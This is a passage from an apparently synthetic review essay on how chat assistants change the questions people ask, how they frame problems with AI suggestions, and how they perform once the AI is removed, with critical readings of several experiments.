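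However, the AI users put more into each query. Out of five possible elements (two vehicles, two measurements and one calculation), the average query contained 3.4 with the AI and 1.8 with the search engine. Multiplying by the number of queries gives roughly 6.5 elements per task with the AI and 4.5 with the search engine, so the AI users' fewer queries did not mean they asked about less. The tasks also differed, because each pair of SUVs had one right answer and there was no reason to continue after finding it, while a newspaper reader can always look up something else.

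### Pupils who seldom asked twice

Asking again matters most when the first answer is poor, but people have to notice that it is. Abdelghani, Murayama and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Understanding*, studied this with 63 French pupils aged 14 and 15, who had an hour to work through six science problems with ChatGPT 3.5. Each problem came with a suggested question for ChatGPT. Some were precise and included the context, while others were vague. The pupils judged the suggestion, then used it or wrote their own question, and rated every answer. They could ask as many further questions as they liked before explaining the science in up to three sentences of their own.

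The pupils could hardly tell the good suggestions from the vague ones. Their average score was 0.19 on a scale where 0 means guessing, about what they would get by approving 54% of the good suggestions and 46% of the vague ones. The difference from guessing was not statistically significant. They also used 76% of the suggestions they had called inefficient.

About three-quarters of the pupils wrote at least one question of their own. The researchers judged these questions by ChatGPT's answers, classing an answer as high-level if it was clear and dealt with mechanisms or inferences, and as low-level if it was vague, circular or an isolated fact. The pupils' own questions led to high-level answers 39% of the time, only slightly more often than the deliberately vague suggestions (31%), compared with 84% for the precise suggestions. A newer model might well give good explanations in response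 to many of the same questions, so the answers would improve even though the questions had not.

The pupils accepted 71% of the low-level answers as useful and 76% of the high-level ones. The scoring partly explains why they appear unable to tell the two apart. The researchers counted the middle rating as acceptance, which the scale described as general or incomplete information that did not fully help. A pupil who gave a vague answer the middle rating was arguably right.

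Only 14 of the 63 pupils asked ChatGPT any follow-up questions, and they asked 22 in total. The pupils sent 400 questions for 378 attempts at a problem, so they nearly always asked once and stopped. The paper reports that pupils followed up 31.8% of the time when they had correctly rated an answer as unsatisfactory. But 7 of the 22 follow-ups came after vague suggestions, which is also 31.8%, so the figure may not measure what the paper says it does.

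In the end, the pupils explained the science correctly 51% of the time. They did better if they had received more high-level answers and if they had followed up on low-level ones. The link with high-level answers is unsurprising, because it is hard to write a deep explanation without having read one.

Pupils with more positive attitudes to AI were worse at telling good suggestions from bad (a correlation of −0.49) and worse at judging answers. Those who felt surer of their knowledge of a topic were also worse at judging answers about it. Pupils who reported more skill at planning and monitoring their own learning, which is part of metacognition, judged the suggestions somewhat better (0.30), but that skill had no direct link with asking follow-up questions. The pupils who asked the most follow-ups tended to see AI as less fair, less useful and more effort to use.

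Abdelghani and colleagues cite earlier research in which children recognized unsatisfying answers by age ten, and they attribute the difference from their own results to ChatGPT's authoritative tone and its lack of the cues a human tutor gives. This explanation is plausible, but nobody in their study worked without ChatGPT. Fourteen-year-olds with ten minutes per problem may ask just as few follow-up questions when working with a textbook or a teacher. The study shows that these pupils were poor at a skill that other researchers are trying to teach children with software agents, but not whether ChatGPT made them any worse at it.

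Adults also accept wrong answers. For the last pair of SUVs, Spatharioti and colleagues chose a vehicle whose cargo space GPT-3.5 tended to get wrong. Ninety-three percent of the people with a search engine picked the right vehicle, compared with 47% of those with the AI. Of the 51 AI users, 30 made a single query, and 23 of these got a wrong answer and accepted it. All 11 who made four or more queries chose correctly, without catching an error, by splitting the problem into smaller questions that the model answered correctly. Nobody who received a wrong answer asked again about the same vehicle or measurement.

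The researchers then ran a second experiment in which 120 people used an AI tool, and some of them saw doubtful numbers highlighted in red. Among participants who opened the hard task with a complex comparison of the two vehicles, 15 of 31 with highlighting asked a meaningful follow-up question, compared with 2 of 19 without it. This suggests that users who asked only one question were mostly unaware of a problem rather than too lazy to check, which fits Loewenstein's account of curiosity, in which people pursue only the gaps in their knowledge that they notice.

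### Eight days with ChatGPT or Google

To learn whether an assistant changes how people explore a subject, researchers need a comparison group and more than an hour. In *Learning by Chatting?*, Mittal, Blodgett and Liao (2026) randomly assigned 80 people to learn about nutrition and meal planning on eight weekdays, 40 with ChatGPT and 40 with Google. The Google group added "-ai" to every search to remove the AI summary that Google now shows above many results, and the researchers checked this on screenshots.

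Every morning, the participants received a subtopic, such as macronutrients (carbohydrates, protein and fat) or eating healthily while traveling. They explored it however they liked with their assigned tool for at least ten minutes, then wrote a diary entry about how they had looked for information. At the end, they took a knowledge test.

Only 14 people in the ChatGPT group and 21 in the Google group completed the study. Some dropped out because they found the diaries and screenshots a burden, and the researchers removed others for poor entries. Because more than half of the participants left or were removed, random assignment no longer guarantees that the remaining groups are alike, although they had scored about equally on three questions before the study began.

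The test had nine multiple-choice and four open questions, worth 17 points in all. The ChatGPT group averaged 11.62 and the Google group 12.86. Mittal and colleagues report a p-value of 0.069 and describe a trend toward worse learning with ChatGPT. Their p-value is one-sided, so it counts only differences in the direction they expected. The usual two-sided test gives about 0.14, and the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 0.4 points in ChatGPT's favor to 2.9 in Google's. The data are therefore compatible with either no harm or a large one.

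The researchers wrote questions for three levels of learning: receptive (remembering and understanding), critical (applying and evaluating) and creative (making a three-day meal plan). The groups differed significantly on two questions, both testing critical learning. On the first, interpreting a nutrition label, 20 of the 21 Google users answered correctly, compared with 8 of the 14 ChatGPT users. The groups had done about equally well on this question before the study. On the second, comparing animal and plant sources of protein, 12 Google users and 3 ChatGPT users answered correctly.

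The diaries contain possible reasons for both results. Several ChatGPT users complained that they never saw a real label, and one wrote that ChatGPT assumed everyone eats meat. But the researchers tested nine multiple-choice questions separately, and neither difference would remain statistically significant after a standard correction for that many tests. The level-by-level results are best treated as a hypothesis to test in a bigger study.

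The diaries are more informative about exploration. Mittal and colleagues coded 98 entries from the ChatGPT group and 140 from the Google group using the information scientist David Ellis's model, which divides information seeking into stages from starting to ending. The table gives the percentage of entries that described each behavior.

| Stage and behavior | ChatGPT | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Starting with a narrow query | 33% | 4% |
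| Chaining: following up on one's own initiative | 37% | 28% |
| Browsing without a specific need | 9% | 44% |
| Differentiating by personal relevance | 44% | 49% |
| Differentiating by credibility | 0% | 31% |
| Differentiating by type of information needed | 0% | 10% |
| Monitoring particular sources | 0% | 19% |
| Extracting facts and principles | 66% | 97% |
| Extracting finished items, such as meal plans | 47% | 6% |
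| Verifying with another source | 3% | 19% |
| Ending unsatisfied | 12% | 11% |

Differentiating means filtering information by some standard. The ChatGPT group mentioned it 43 times and the Google group 125 times. The Google group wrote more entries, but its rate was also higher, at 0.89 mentions per entry against 0.44. All 43 ChatGPT mentions concerned personal relevance, such as a vegetarian skipping the meat. Google users also judged whether a source was trustworthy and whether it suited their purpose. One found that Reddit threads and blogs worked for tips but not for the science of macronutrients.

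Mittal and colleagues warn that these counts are not measurements. People don't write down everything they do, and the first author did most of the coding. Some of the gaps also come from the design of the tools. Google users choose among ten websites, so they can write about credibility, while someone reading a single synthesized answer has little to compare it with. This difference reflects what each tool lets people do more than how diligent they were, but it still matters because comparing sources is one way people discover a disagreement or an omission.

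The starting queries are the most interesting result for problem finding. A Google user typically began with a general question, such as how much of each macronutrient a balanced meal should contain. One ChatGPT user instead gave their height, weight and activity level and asked how much to eat. The researchers attribute such narrow starts to the conversational format, which led people to treat ChatGPT as a personal coach. Other participants started narrow because they continued an earlier conversation. One person did ask a broad question, but got a personalized guide because ChatGPT had kept details from the previous day.

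Starting with a narrow question can be reasonable. How much a person of a certain size should eat is a better-defined question than how much people should eat in general, and may well be the one the person cares about. But a narrow question already assumes what kind of problem the person has. Someone who asks for a diet to fit her weight may never consider that her trouble could be sleep or the cost of food. The difference in browsing may matter even more, since people come across things they did not know to ask about by looking around without a specific need. The art students who handled more objects before drawing were doing something similar.

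The researchers chose the subject and each day's subtopic, so the experiment tests exploration more than problem finding. The researchers also asked participants to describe in their diaries at least one other information need from that day. Those entries would have been closer to problem finding, but the paper analyzes only the entries about the assigned topics.

### Seeing more without asking about more

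Mittal's participants explored less widely with ChatGPT, but Washington Post readers consumed a wider range of topics with AI answers. Lee and colleagues measured the readers' breadth as an effective number of topics, meaning the number that would give the same spread if a person consumed each topic equally. It averaged 4.58 with ordinary search and 5.55 with AI answers. The ten most popular topics made up 40.7% of what readers consumed with ordinary search and 36.7% with AI answers.

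For these figures, the researchers counted an AI answer as read once it appeared on screen, and inferred its topics from the articles it cited. When they counted only the articles that people opened, readers with AI answers did not spread their reading over significantly more topics. They also found no sign that these readers searched for less popular subjects. The extra breadth came mainly from what the answers contained.

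This helps reconcile the two experiments. An AI answer that draws on five articles may broaden what a reader sees by mentioning things she would never have searched for, while a week of personalized conversation may narrow it. The newspaper's readers could also still browse the ordinary results below the AI answers, whereas ChatGPT users had only the conversation.

*From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery* (2026) compared several tools in a small study of people exploring content with only a vague idea of what they wanted. It measured how much more varied their exploration became in bits of entropy, where each extra bit doubles the effective number of categories. Search added 0.58 bits and a chat led by the user added 0.43, and the two did not differ significantly in breadth of exploration. A chat that the AI opened and guided added 1.24 bits, which multiplies the effective number of categories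 by about 2.4. So chat doesn't inevitably narrow exploration, and much depends on who leads it. But if an AI supplies the directions, people can explore more widely while finding fewer of the directions themselves.

### What people learn from an answer they did not assemble

Most randomized comparisons of chat and search have measured what people learn rather than how they ask questions. They are still relevant here because people use what they know to notice gaps. In an early study, *Cognitive ease at a cost*, Stadler, Bannert and Sailer (2024) found that students who researched a scientific question with an LLM made less mental effort than those who used a search engine, but their inquiry had less depth.

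*Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (2025), by marketing professors Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun, reports the largest set of experiments, with seven studies and 10,462 participants. Melumad describes the usual design in *Learning via ChatGPT leads to shallower knowledge than using Google search* (2025). The researchers randomly assigned participants to learn about a practical topic, such as growing a vegetable garden, from either an LLM or ordinary Google results. Participants could prompt or search for as long as they wanted, and then wrote advice on the topic to a friend.

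The LLM users put less effort into the advice and wrote shorter, less factual and more generic texts. According to infoDOCKET (2025), a news site for librarians, 1,501 evaluators who did not know how the writers had learned rated the LLM users' advice as less helpful, informative and trustworthy. The difference persisted when Melumad and Yun gave both groups the same facts, and also when everyone used Google and only some saw its AI summaries. Less varied material from the LLM therefore probably doesn't fully explain the difference, and it seems to matter that people gather and combine the material themselves.

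In another experiment, the researchers added web links to the LLM's answers. People who had read the summary showed little interest in opening the sources, and their knowledge remained shallower. Washington Post readers opened the cited articles fairly often, but they read 18% fewer articles per search than readers without AI answers. They read 6% more articles overall only because they searched more.

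Advice to a friend is an indirect measure of knowledge, since people who write less may know more than they write down. Melumad's LLM users also felt they had learned less than the Google users felt they had. This counts against the worry that people who read an assistant's polished answer will feel they know enough and stop. These users seemed to know their understanding was shallow, but they did not go on to deepen it.

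Yu and Karatoprak Ersen (2026), in *Search or Chat?*, found no such harm. They preregistered their hypotheses and randomly assigned 194 people to research a debated statement (for example, that students should have to wear school uniforms) with either a chatbot based on GPT-5 mini or a search engine. Participants listed arguments for and against the statement before and after the research. Chatbot users added 2.77 new arguments on average, and search engine users added 2.58. Their average critical reasoning scores were 2.82 and 2.85 respectively, on a scale from 0 to 4. Chatbot users also spent longer on the research, 479 seconds compared with 329, and typed more prompts than search engine users typed queries.

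This is a useful correction to Melumad and Yun's findings, but it doesn't refute them. The 95% interval for the difference in new arguments runs from about 0.4 fewer with the chatbot to 0.8 more, so a modest loss remains possible. Yu and Karatoprak Ersen also chose long-standing debates, on which most people can already think of several arguments, whereas someone who has never grown vegetables depends on what she reads. Listing arguments also takes less synthesis than writing a page of advice. The most likely interpretation is that chat makes little difference when people collect points about a familiar subject, and does some harm when they have to build an understanding of an unfamiliar one.

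### Requests for finished work

The comparisons so far assume that people want information, but much of the time they want an assistant to write, program or plan something for them. Mittal and colleagues cite usage logs that show heavy use for such work. Logs alone can't show how much searching this use displaces, because many of these requests replace tasks, such as drafting a letter, that never involved a web search.

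Requests for information are also hard to separate from requests for finished work, because people who ask for one may receive the other. One of Mittal's participants asked how much of each macronutrient a balanced meal should have, and ChatGPT returned a meal plan and then offered a grocery list. A Google user who searched for much the same thing found a dietitian's blog that gave the recommended range for each macronutrient. The ChatGPT user had always found making meal plans overwhelming and intended to keep using ChatGPT for them after the study. That may be sensible, but a person who receives a plan has fewer occasions to wonder how plans work or whether she needs one.

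Semrush, a marketing company, concluded that ChatGPT was expanding search rather than replacing Google. Its analysis, cited in *The New Shape of Search* (2026), followed the same people's browsing before and after they began using ChatGPT, in data from January 2024 to June 2025. The analysis had no randomized comparison, so people may have started using ChatGPT when they had more to look up anyway.

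### Number, kind and breadth

An assistant probably leads people to type more questions when they are free to keep going, as newspaper readers are, and fewer when one detailed question is enough. The Washington Post experiment is the best evidence for an increase, because it was large and randomized and took place where people were already reading. But some of the questions people now ask assistants would once have been asked elsewhere, as the falling number of questions on public forums suggests. None of these experiments counted the questions people ask colleagues or silently ask themselves, so people could be typing more questions while wondering less.

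The evidence that people ask an AI different kinds of questions is more consistent. They ask more directly, include more in each question, and often begin with their own circumstances. Asking directly helps with the immediate task, as it did for Cheng's writers, but seems to hurt when people have framed the problem wrongly or the answer is wrong. The evidence on follow-up questions is less consistent. Newspaper readers and Mittal's ChatGPT users asked more of them than their comparison groups, but the French pupils and the SUV buyers rarely asked any, even when the answer was poor. People seem more willing to continue a conversation that is going well than to question a poor answer.

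AI answers can expose people to more topics than a list of links does, but nobody has shown that they lead people to ask about more topics. Mittal's diary study of 35 people, which covered only one subject, suggests that personalized chat leads people to ask about fewer. Because the participants had their assistants throughout, such a change would be displacement rather than a loss of ability.

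## Framing a problem with an AI's suggestions

The building owner could also ask an assistant for other ways to frame the elevator complaint. She would get ten within seconds, probably including some she would never have thought of. She could accept one as written with almost no effort, edit one that looked promising, or compare them with one another and with her own view. To compare them properly, she would have to work out what each frame assumes about her tenants and find out whether it is true.

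Assisted performance concerns whether a person using an AI's suggestions ends up with a better frame than she would have found alone. Recognizing a good frame is usually easier than inventing one, but a plausible first suggestion may keep her from looking for others.

### Staying close to the first idea

People fixate on examples even when no AI is involved. *The Effects of Generative AI on Design Fixation and Divergent Thinking* (Wadinambiarachchi, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) describes the classic experiments, which Jansson and Smith published in 1991. Some participants received a design problem with an example solution, and others received only the problem. Both groups produced about the same number of designs, but those who had seen the example produced designs more like it. Fixation is often unconscious, as when people copy a feature of the example that doesn't suit the task. It can also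 be deliberate, as when a company prefers to develop the kind of product it already understands.

Experts can also fixate on a familiar solution. *The Double-Edged Roles of Generative AI in the Creative Process*, by Hou, Wang and colleagues, cites studies of expert chess players who saw positions with two solutions, a well-known one in five steps and a less familiar one in three. Most chose the five-step solution and overlooked the shorter one. Experts in this situation often believe they are still looking for a better solution.

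An AI could reduce fixation by showing people alternatives, or it could supply the example they get stuck on. Few experiments on this have tested problem frames directly, and the largest of those used a problem about lunch. Most concern pictures and product ideas.

### Nine steps and an office lunch

Shin, Polyanskaya and colleagues (2025), in *No Evidence for LLMs Being Useful in Problem Reframing*, wrote the following problem for an experiment with designers. An office's employees have always had lunch together, which has helped them bond. The office has grown, and now nobody can find a restaurant that suits everyone. Some people care most about the food, others about the price or the walk. They either argue for too long about where to go or end up eating separately.

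Kees Dorst developed his nine-step method by studying how designers reframe problems in practice. *Fluid Transformers and Creative Analogies* (Ding, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2023) recounts one of his cases, in which designers dealt with night-time violence in King's Cross by comparing the area to a music festival. The comparison changed the problem from preventing crime to providing entertainment. The table applies the method to the office lunch. Any details in the right-hand column that weren't in the original problem are invented.

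| Step | What designers do | The office lunch |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Archaeology | Find out how the problem arose and what people have tried | The tradition began when the office was small, and long discussions haven't saved it |
| 2. Paradox | Identify what makes the problem hard | Lunch is valuable because everyone comes, but the more people come, the harder they are to please |
| 3. Context | Set the paradox aside and study the people directly involved | Some employees are saving money, and others have only half an hour |
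| 4. Field | Consider everyone who might be involved | New hires, restaurant owners, people who bring food from home |
| 5. Themes | Look for deeper concerns that these people share | Feeling included, having a real break |
| 6. Frames | Use a theme to see the problem as a different kind of problem | How can colleagues who rarely meet get to know each other? |
| 7. Futures | Imagine how things would work under the new frame | Small mixed groups each pick their own restaurant |
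| 8. Transformation | Check what is feasible and what would have to change | Employees would have to give up eating as one group |
| 9. Integration | Make the frame part of how the organization works | Every new hire joins a lunch group in the first week |

Sood, Wan and colleagues point out in *What makes LLM-generated Answers Valuable for Research Problem Reframing?* that the method's first three steps deepen a designer's understanding before anyone proposes a frame. The sixth step is a creative leap, which the method prepares for but can't guarantee. Someone who asks an AI for a list of frames gets the product of the sixth step without having done the first five, and may not know enough to recognize an excellent frame in the list.

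### Four ways to reframe

In August 2024, Shin and colleagues recruited 456 people with design experience through two crowdsourcing websites. They randomly assigned each person to one of four ways of working and one of three problems. The problems were the office lunch, smokers dropping cigarette butts despite fines and ashtrays, and older delivery drivers objecting to an age limit meant to reduce accidents.

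One group worked without AI, and the other three used GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI. In the "direct" condition, people pressed a button and GPT-4o wrote a set of alternative frames, which they could regenerate as often as they liked. In the "structured" condition, GPT-4o worked through its own version of Dorst's steps, and people could read, regenerate or add to the results at each stage. In the "free-form" condition, people chatted with ChatGPT however they wanted.

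Each participant submitted two frames and then chose the one they liked better. All frames followed the same format, which was to approach the problem as if it were a different one and suggest what the solution could then be. People with an AI could submit its frames unchanged, though a bonus for the best tenth of participants gave them some reason to improve on them.

After exclusions, 280 frames remained, one per person. Fifteen participants who had done well on a quiz about reframing rated the frames for novelty and usefulness, without knowing how each person had worked. Four frames for the lunch problem illustrate the range of ratings.

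| | High novelty | Low novelty |
|---|---|---|
| High usefulness | Make the decision a game, with points for joining lunches and voting on places | Rotate lunch spots among workers on a schedule |
| Low usefulness | Treat growth as an opportunity, and have people eat at their desks and talk over Zoom | Stop having the same lunch as each other |

AI users' frames were not significantly more novel or useful than those of people who worked alone, and no two of the four groups differed significantly. AI users also reported about as much agency (the sense that they were doing the reframing) and ownership of the result as people who worked alone. They rated the tools as fairly helpful, between 61 and 65 on a scale whose developers regard 50 to 90 as good support. So people can find an AI helpful for reframing without producing measurably better frames.

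Of the 218 AI users, 93 described difficulty building on the AI's ideas. The most common complaint, from 31 people, was that the ideas weren't novel. One designer wrote that GPT-4o did not understand why the lunches mattered to people and would never have recognized the need to keep them casual and spontaneous. In Dorst's third step, a designer learns this sort of thing by talking to the employees.

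Shin and colleagues also compared people who understood reframing well with people who didn't. They gave the 280 participants a five-question quiz and classed the 79 who answered at least three questions correctly as experts. High scorers weren't necessarily more experienced. The five people with perfect scores averaged three years of design experience, while those with two correct answers averaged almost nine. Among AI users, the high scorers' frames were 12.54% more novel than the low scorers' (p = 0.01), though not significantly more useful. The high scorers also felt more agency, particularly in the structured condition, where the difference was 15.69%. The researchers concluded that AI had widened the gap between more and less competent designers.

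### How far to trust the result

After assigning people to groups at random, the researchers excluded 176 of them, nearly two in five. Some had failed attention checks or used the wrong format. Others had spent less than ten minutes on the task, a rule that removes more people from whichever condition is quickest. The researchers also excluded people who had an AI but didn't use it, which could only affect the AI groups. If these were confident designers who saw no need for help, the AI groups lost good people whom the unaided group would have kept, and that could hide a benefit of AI. If they were careless, excluding them could make AI look better than it was. If the assignment was even, the four groups started with about 114 people each, but they ended with between 58 and 88. Reassuringly, the share of high scorers on the quiz was similar in all four.

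The lack of a significant difference doesn't show that AI made no difference. With 62 people working alone and 218 using AI, the 95% interval extends roughly 0.28 standard deviations on either side of the estimate. The experiment could easily have missed a benefit that lifted the average designer from the 50th to about the 60th percentile, or an equally large harm. There were also few ratings per frame. Fifteen raters judged 36 frames each, which gives an average of fewer than two ratings per frame, and the five judges of the art students' drawings had already disagreed a good deal. The experiment is good evidence against a large benefit from GPT-4o but provides little evidence about a small one.

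The claim about a widening gap is weaker. Shin and colleagues found a significant gap in novelty between high and low scorers who used AI, and no significant gap between those who worked alone. But only 18 high scorers and 44 low scorers worked alone, compared with 61 and 157 who used AI. With so few people working alone, a gap of the same size would have had a p-value of about 0.15, which is not significant. The researchers would need to test whether the two gaps differed to show that AI widened the gap, and they report no such test. People who understand reframing may write more novel frames with or without AI.

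Shin and colleagues propose that low scorers among the AI users accepted the AI's frames too readily, while high scorers filtered and refined them. That is plausible, but they did not observe people closely enough to test it. They also did not have the raters judge frames that GPT-4o had written alone.

### Older and newer models

An earlier experiment gave a more favorable impression. Ding and colleagues used GPT-3 to generate analogies between a design problem and a situation in an unrelated field. One of the examples they gave the model compared a sales manager whose customers have less money with a software developer whose website has too many visitors. People who were reformulating design problems gave the analogies a median rating of 4 out of 5 for helpfulness, and they visibly changed their formulation of the problem in about 80% of cases.

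This is compatible with what Shin's group found. A person can change a frame often and feel helped without arriving at a better one. Ding's group measured helpfulness and change rather than whether the new formulations were better. The form of the help may also matter, because an analogy from another field leaves the person to work out what it implies for the problem, while GPT-4o's frames were already complete. A researcher's predictions of which analogies would be useful did not correlate with how helpful people found them, so it may be hard for anyone to choose good suggestions for someone else.

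Today's best models are far more capable than GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, and may well write more original frames, since lack of novelty was the main complaint about GPT-4o. Sood and colleagues used a newer model, gpt-oss-120b, with seven research students in fields from statistics to psychology. Each student took notes on papers, posed three open research questions, and then sorted 27 AI answers into interesting and useless ones. The researchers identified two kinds of answer among those the students valued, reinforcing and reorienting. Only the reorienting kind sounds like reframing, so a student could find an answer interesting without changing her view of the problem. The study had only seven students, who wrote no frames of their own to compare with the AI's, so it doesn't update Shin's result. Even a better model would still need somebody to find out what an office values about its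 lunches and supply that information.

### Robots that looked like the example

The clearest evidence that AI can increase fixation comes from a study of image generation. In May 2023, Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues asked 60 people with some experience of visual design to sketch as many ideas as they could in 20 minutes for a chatbot's avatar, which was to be kind, loving, caring and intelligent. All saw the same example, a boxy robot with 14 features that the researchers could count, such as an antenna, a gripper and a heart. Twenty worked without support, twenty could search Google Images, and twenty could use version 4 of Midjourney, which generates images from written prompts.

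The researchers measured fixation by counting how many of the robot's 14 features appeared in each sketch. They estimated with a statistical model that a typical sketch contained about 3.3 of these features when people had no support, 4.6 with image search, and 4.9 with Midjourney. Some of the features, such as eyes and a mouth, would appear in nearly any character, but this applies equally to all three groups.

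There is strong evidence that AI users copied more of the example than people without support, but not that they copied more than people with Google Images, because the difference between those two groups was much smaller than its uncertainty. The problem may therefore be looking at pictures in general rather than AI in particular. The other results were also weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. The researchers estimate a 76% probability that Midjourney reduced the number of sketches and an 86% probability that it reduced their variety, and they describe the effect on originality as negligible.

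The prompts show how people became fixated. Many repeated ideas from the brief and the example they had been given. Of 117 prompts, 44% contained a word from the written brief, and 57% contained "robot", "chatbot" or a near variant. One person asked for a kind, loving, caring robot, combining the brief and the example. About 44% of the images Midjourney produced showed humanoid robots similar to the example.

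Sketches also tended to share more features with the example when the images people had just seen shared more features with it (a correlation of 0.56). This doesn't establish that the images caused the copying, because someone already thinking of robots will both ask for images of robots and draw them. But in interviews, some participants said they had copied what they saw and then adjusted it.

Some people stopped drawing on the robot but fixated on something else. One participant typed "goddess", drew a woman's face, and then drew two more that closely resembled Midjourney's images. Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues call this fixation displacement. Their measure of fixation does not capture it because the faces had little in common with the robot. Another participant kept asking Midjourney for different things, from dragons to motherly love to Einstein, and finished with an abstract design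 unlike anything before it.

### Posters with and without AI

Hou and colleagues reached a seemingly opposite conclusion in two experiments published in *Information Systems Research*. In the first, 192 students at a university known for design made a poster to promote a rural county in China. Of these, 84 were design majors, whom the researchers counted as experts, and the rest studied subjects such as marketing. In the second, 120 professional designers created an advertisement for a local farm product.

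The researchers divided the work into an idea stage, in which people sketched concepts, and an implementation stage, in which they turned a concept into a finished design. They randomly assigned people to have an image generator in the idea stage, the implementation stage, both or neither. The students used an early version of Stable Diffusion, and the professionals used Midjourney 6.1. Three design professionals rated the work after each stage from 1 to 7 for novelty, relevance and complexity. The table compares people who had AI in only one stage with those who never had it. The implementation-stage ratings measure how much the work improved after the idea stage.

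| Stage and group | Novelty | Relevance | Complexity | Extra minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas: all students | +1.3 | +0.3 | +1.4 | +7.6 |
| Ideas: professionals | +2.7 | +2.3 | +2.5 | +12.0 |
| Implementation: other students | +0.6 | +0.5 | +1.0 | +1.0 |
| Implementation: design students | +0.2 | +0.1 | +0.2 | +13.2 |
| Implementation: professionals | +0.6 | +0.4 | +0.5 | +14.6 |

In the idea stage, the AI helped everyone, and design students gained about as much as the others. People also tried more ideas with AI. The professionals who used it averaged 3.7, compared with 1.9 for those who didn't. The researchers take this as evidence that AI reduced fixation.

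That is a reasonable reading, but they inferred fixation from novelty ratings and the number of ideas, not from similarity to an example. A designer who tries four images and then copies the best one closely may still be fixated, as the participant with the goddesses was. More ordinary differences could also explain part of the gain. People with AI spent much longer on their ideas, in a stage that took students only about nine minutes on average. Raters may also find a finished-looking generated image more novel and complex than a hasty sketch of an equally good idea.

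In the implementation stage, students without design training produced significantly better work with AI, but design students and professionals did not, and they took significantly longer. The experts also made more revisions, which the researchers attribute to fixation on their usual methods. They may also have revised more because they noticed more faults in the AI's output.

The contrast between experts and novices is less clear than it appears, for much the same reason as in Shin's experiment. The professionals' estimated gain in novelty, 0.6 points, was as large as the untrained students', but it was not statistically significant because the estimate was less precise. In the student experiment, the two groups differed significantly in their gains in complexity and in the extra time they spent, but not in their gains in novelty. The evidence better supports the conclusion that AI slows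 experts down when they are finishing a design.

### Confidence among students in Delft

An AI can also change how people feel about their ideas without changing the ideas' quality. In *The hidden costs of AI-assisted ideation*, a study led from Delft University of Technology, Krajcer, Schut and colleagues (2026) examined this in a design course. Students received a brief for a shared space, such as a meeting place where officials, developers and citizens could work together. Over two weeks, each student developed three concepts without generative AI and then three with ChatGPT 3.5. Of the 96 students, 35 completed everything.

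After using ChatGPT, the students were less confident that their ideas were creative. Their median rating fell from 4 to 3 on a five-point scale, whereas working alone had left their confidence unchanged. They also felt less engaged, stimulated, absorbed and energetic, and considered their concepts less useful. Yet two professional designers, who rated the concepts without knowing which ones the students had made with ChatGPT, found no significant difference in creativity. The students also reported learning less about the problem with ChatGPT, which would matter for framing, but that difference was no longer significant once the researchers corrected for multiple tests.

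The order of the tasks makes these results hard to interpret. Every student came up with three concepts alone, then three more for the same brief with ChatGPT. By the second round, students who had already used their best ideas might have been tired, bored and less sure of themselves whatever tool they used. The researchers sensibly chose this order to keep ChatGPT's suggestions from influencing the unaided work, but it means they can't separate the effect of ChatGPT from the effect of doing a second round.

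The students' use of ChatGPT is more informative. Thirty of them mostly asked it for a complete, detailed concept, often by pasting in the brief or their own version of the design question. Eight said they copied its ideas with little change. One said it felt as though a teammate had come up with the idea and left her to develop it. In follow-up interviews with five students, three had trouble explaining the context or purpose of concepts they had submitted. They had accepted a frame without doing the work needed to defend it. Most of the students would still recommend ChatGPT for generating ideas.

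### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement comes from differences in what the AI produces. An image generator both suggests an idea and draws it. People who can't draw well benefit from the drawing, which probably explains why the untrained students kept gaining in the implementation stage. A frame is a sentence, so anyone who has thought of a good one can write it down. GPT-4o could therefore help Shin's designers only by thinking of better frames than they could, and in 2024 it seldom did.

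Time also explains some of it. The avatar designers had 20 minutes in total, so using Midjourney left them less time to sketch. The poster designers with AI could take longer, and did. If an AI leads people to spend twice as long exploring ideas, the extra time alone might improve the result. That is still a benefit if they would otherwise have stopped.

The two picture experiments also contradict each other less than they seem to, because they measured different things. Wadinambiarachchi's group counted features copied from a known example, while Hou's group had professionals judge how new a poster looked, so one designer could do badly on the first measure and well on the second. Drawing skill matters less when an AI draws, but framing a problem still takes someone with the expertise to judge whether the frame fits the people who have the problem. If high scorers on Shin's quiz do get more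 from AI, this need for judgment would be a natural explanation.

How people ask is probably as important as any of these. In both Melbourne and Delft, people who pasted in the brief got its frame back, but the participant who went from dragons to Einstein used the same kind of tool to get away from that frame. A tool that asks questions instead of supplying frames might encourage more people to move beyond the brief's frame.

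Only Shin's experiment compared the quality of people's frames with and without AI. In the picture and concept experiments, the brief had already defined most of the problem, so they are better evidence about solving problems than about framing them. AI in 2024 probably did not make the average designer's frames much better or much worse, although frames might become more similar when many people use the same AI. A current model may suggest better frames. None of the experiments measured how well people frame a new problem without AI after having used it, since even the Delft students did their unaided work first.

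## What people can do after the AI is taken away

Several short experiments have used the design that can show a loss of ability. People are randomly assigned to practice with or without an AI, and then all take the same test unaided. If the AI users do worse, practicing with the AI is the likely reason.

A lower score can have several causes. AI users may have become worse at something they could do before, or they may have missed practice that made the other group better. They may also be just as capable but less willing to try. In experiments that last an hour or less, losing a skill is the least likely cause, because people rarely forget something like how to add fractions that quickly.

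### Giving up on fractions

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments of this kind with 1,222 paid participants recruited through the website Prolific. In the first, 354 people worked on 15 fraction problems, which progressed from sums like 3/5 + 1/4 to problems like (7/8 − 1/2) × 5/6. For the first 12, the AI group had an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-5. The researchers had given it every solution, so people could type "answer?" and copy the result. They removed the assistant without warning for the last three problems. The control group did all 15 alone. Participants in both groups could skip problems and saw the correct solution after a wrong answer.

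The second experiment repeated this with 667 people. The third gave 201 people reading questions like those in the SAT, an American college entrance exam. People read two short texts and chose how the author of one text would respond to the other. They answered five questions with or without the AI, then three more without it. The table shows how people did on the final three problems.

| Experiment | People analyzed (AI, control) | Solved (AI, control) | Skipped (AI, control) |
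|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fractions | 185, 120 | 0.57, 0.74 | 0.20, 0.11 |
| 2. Fractions | 308, 277 | 0.71, 0.77 | 0.10, 0.07 |
| 3. Reading | 85, 83 | 0.76, 0.89 | 0.08, 0.01 |

The AI groups solved significantly fewer problems in all three experiments. They also skipped significantly more in the first and third, but not in the second (p = 0.24).

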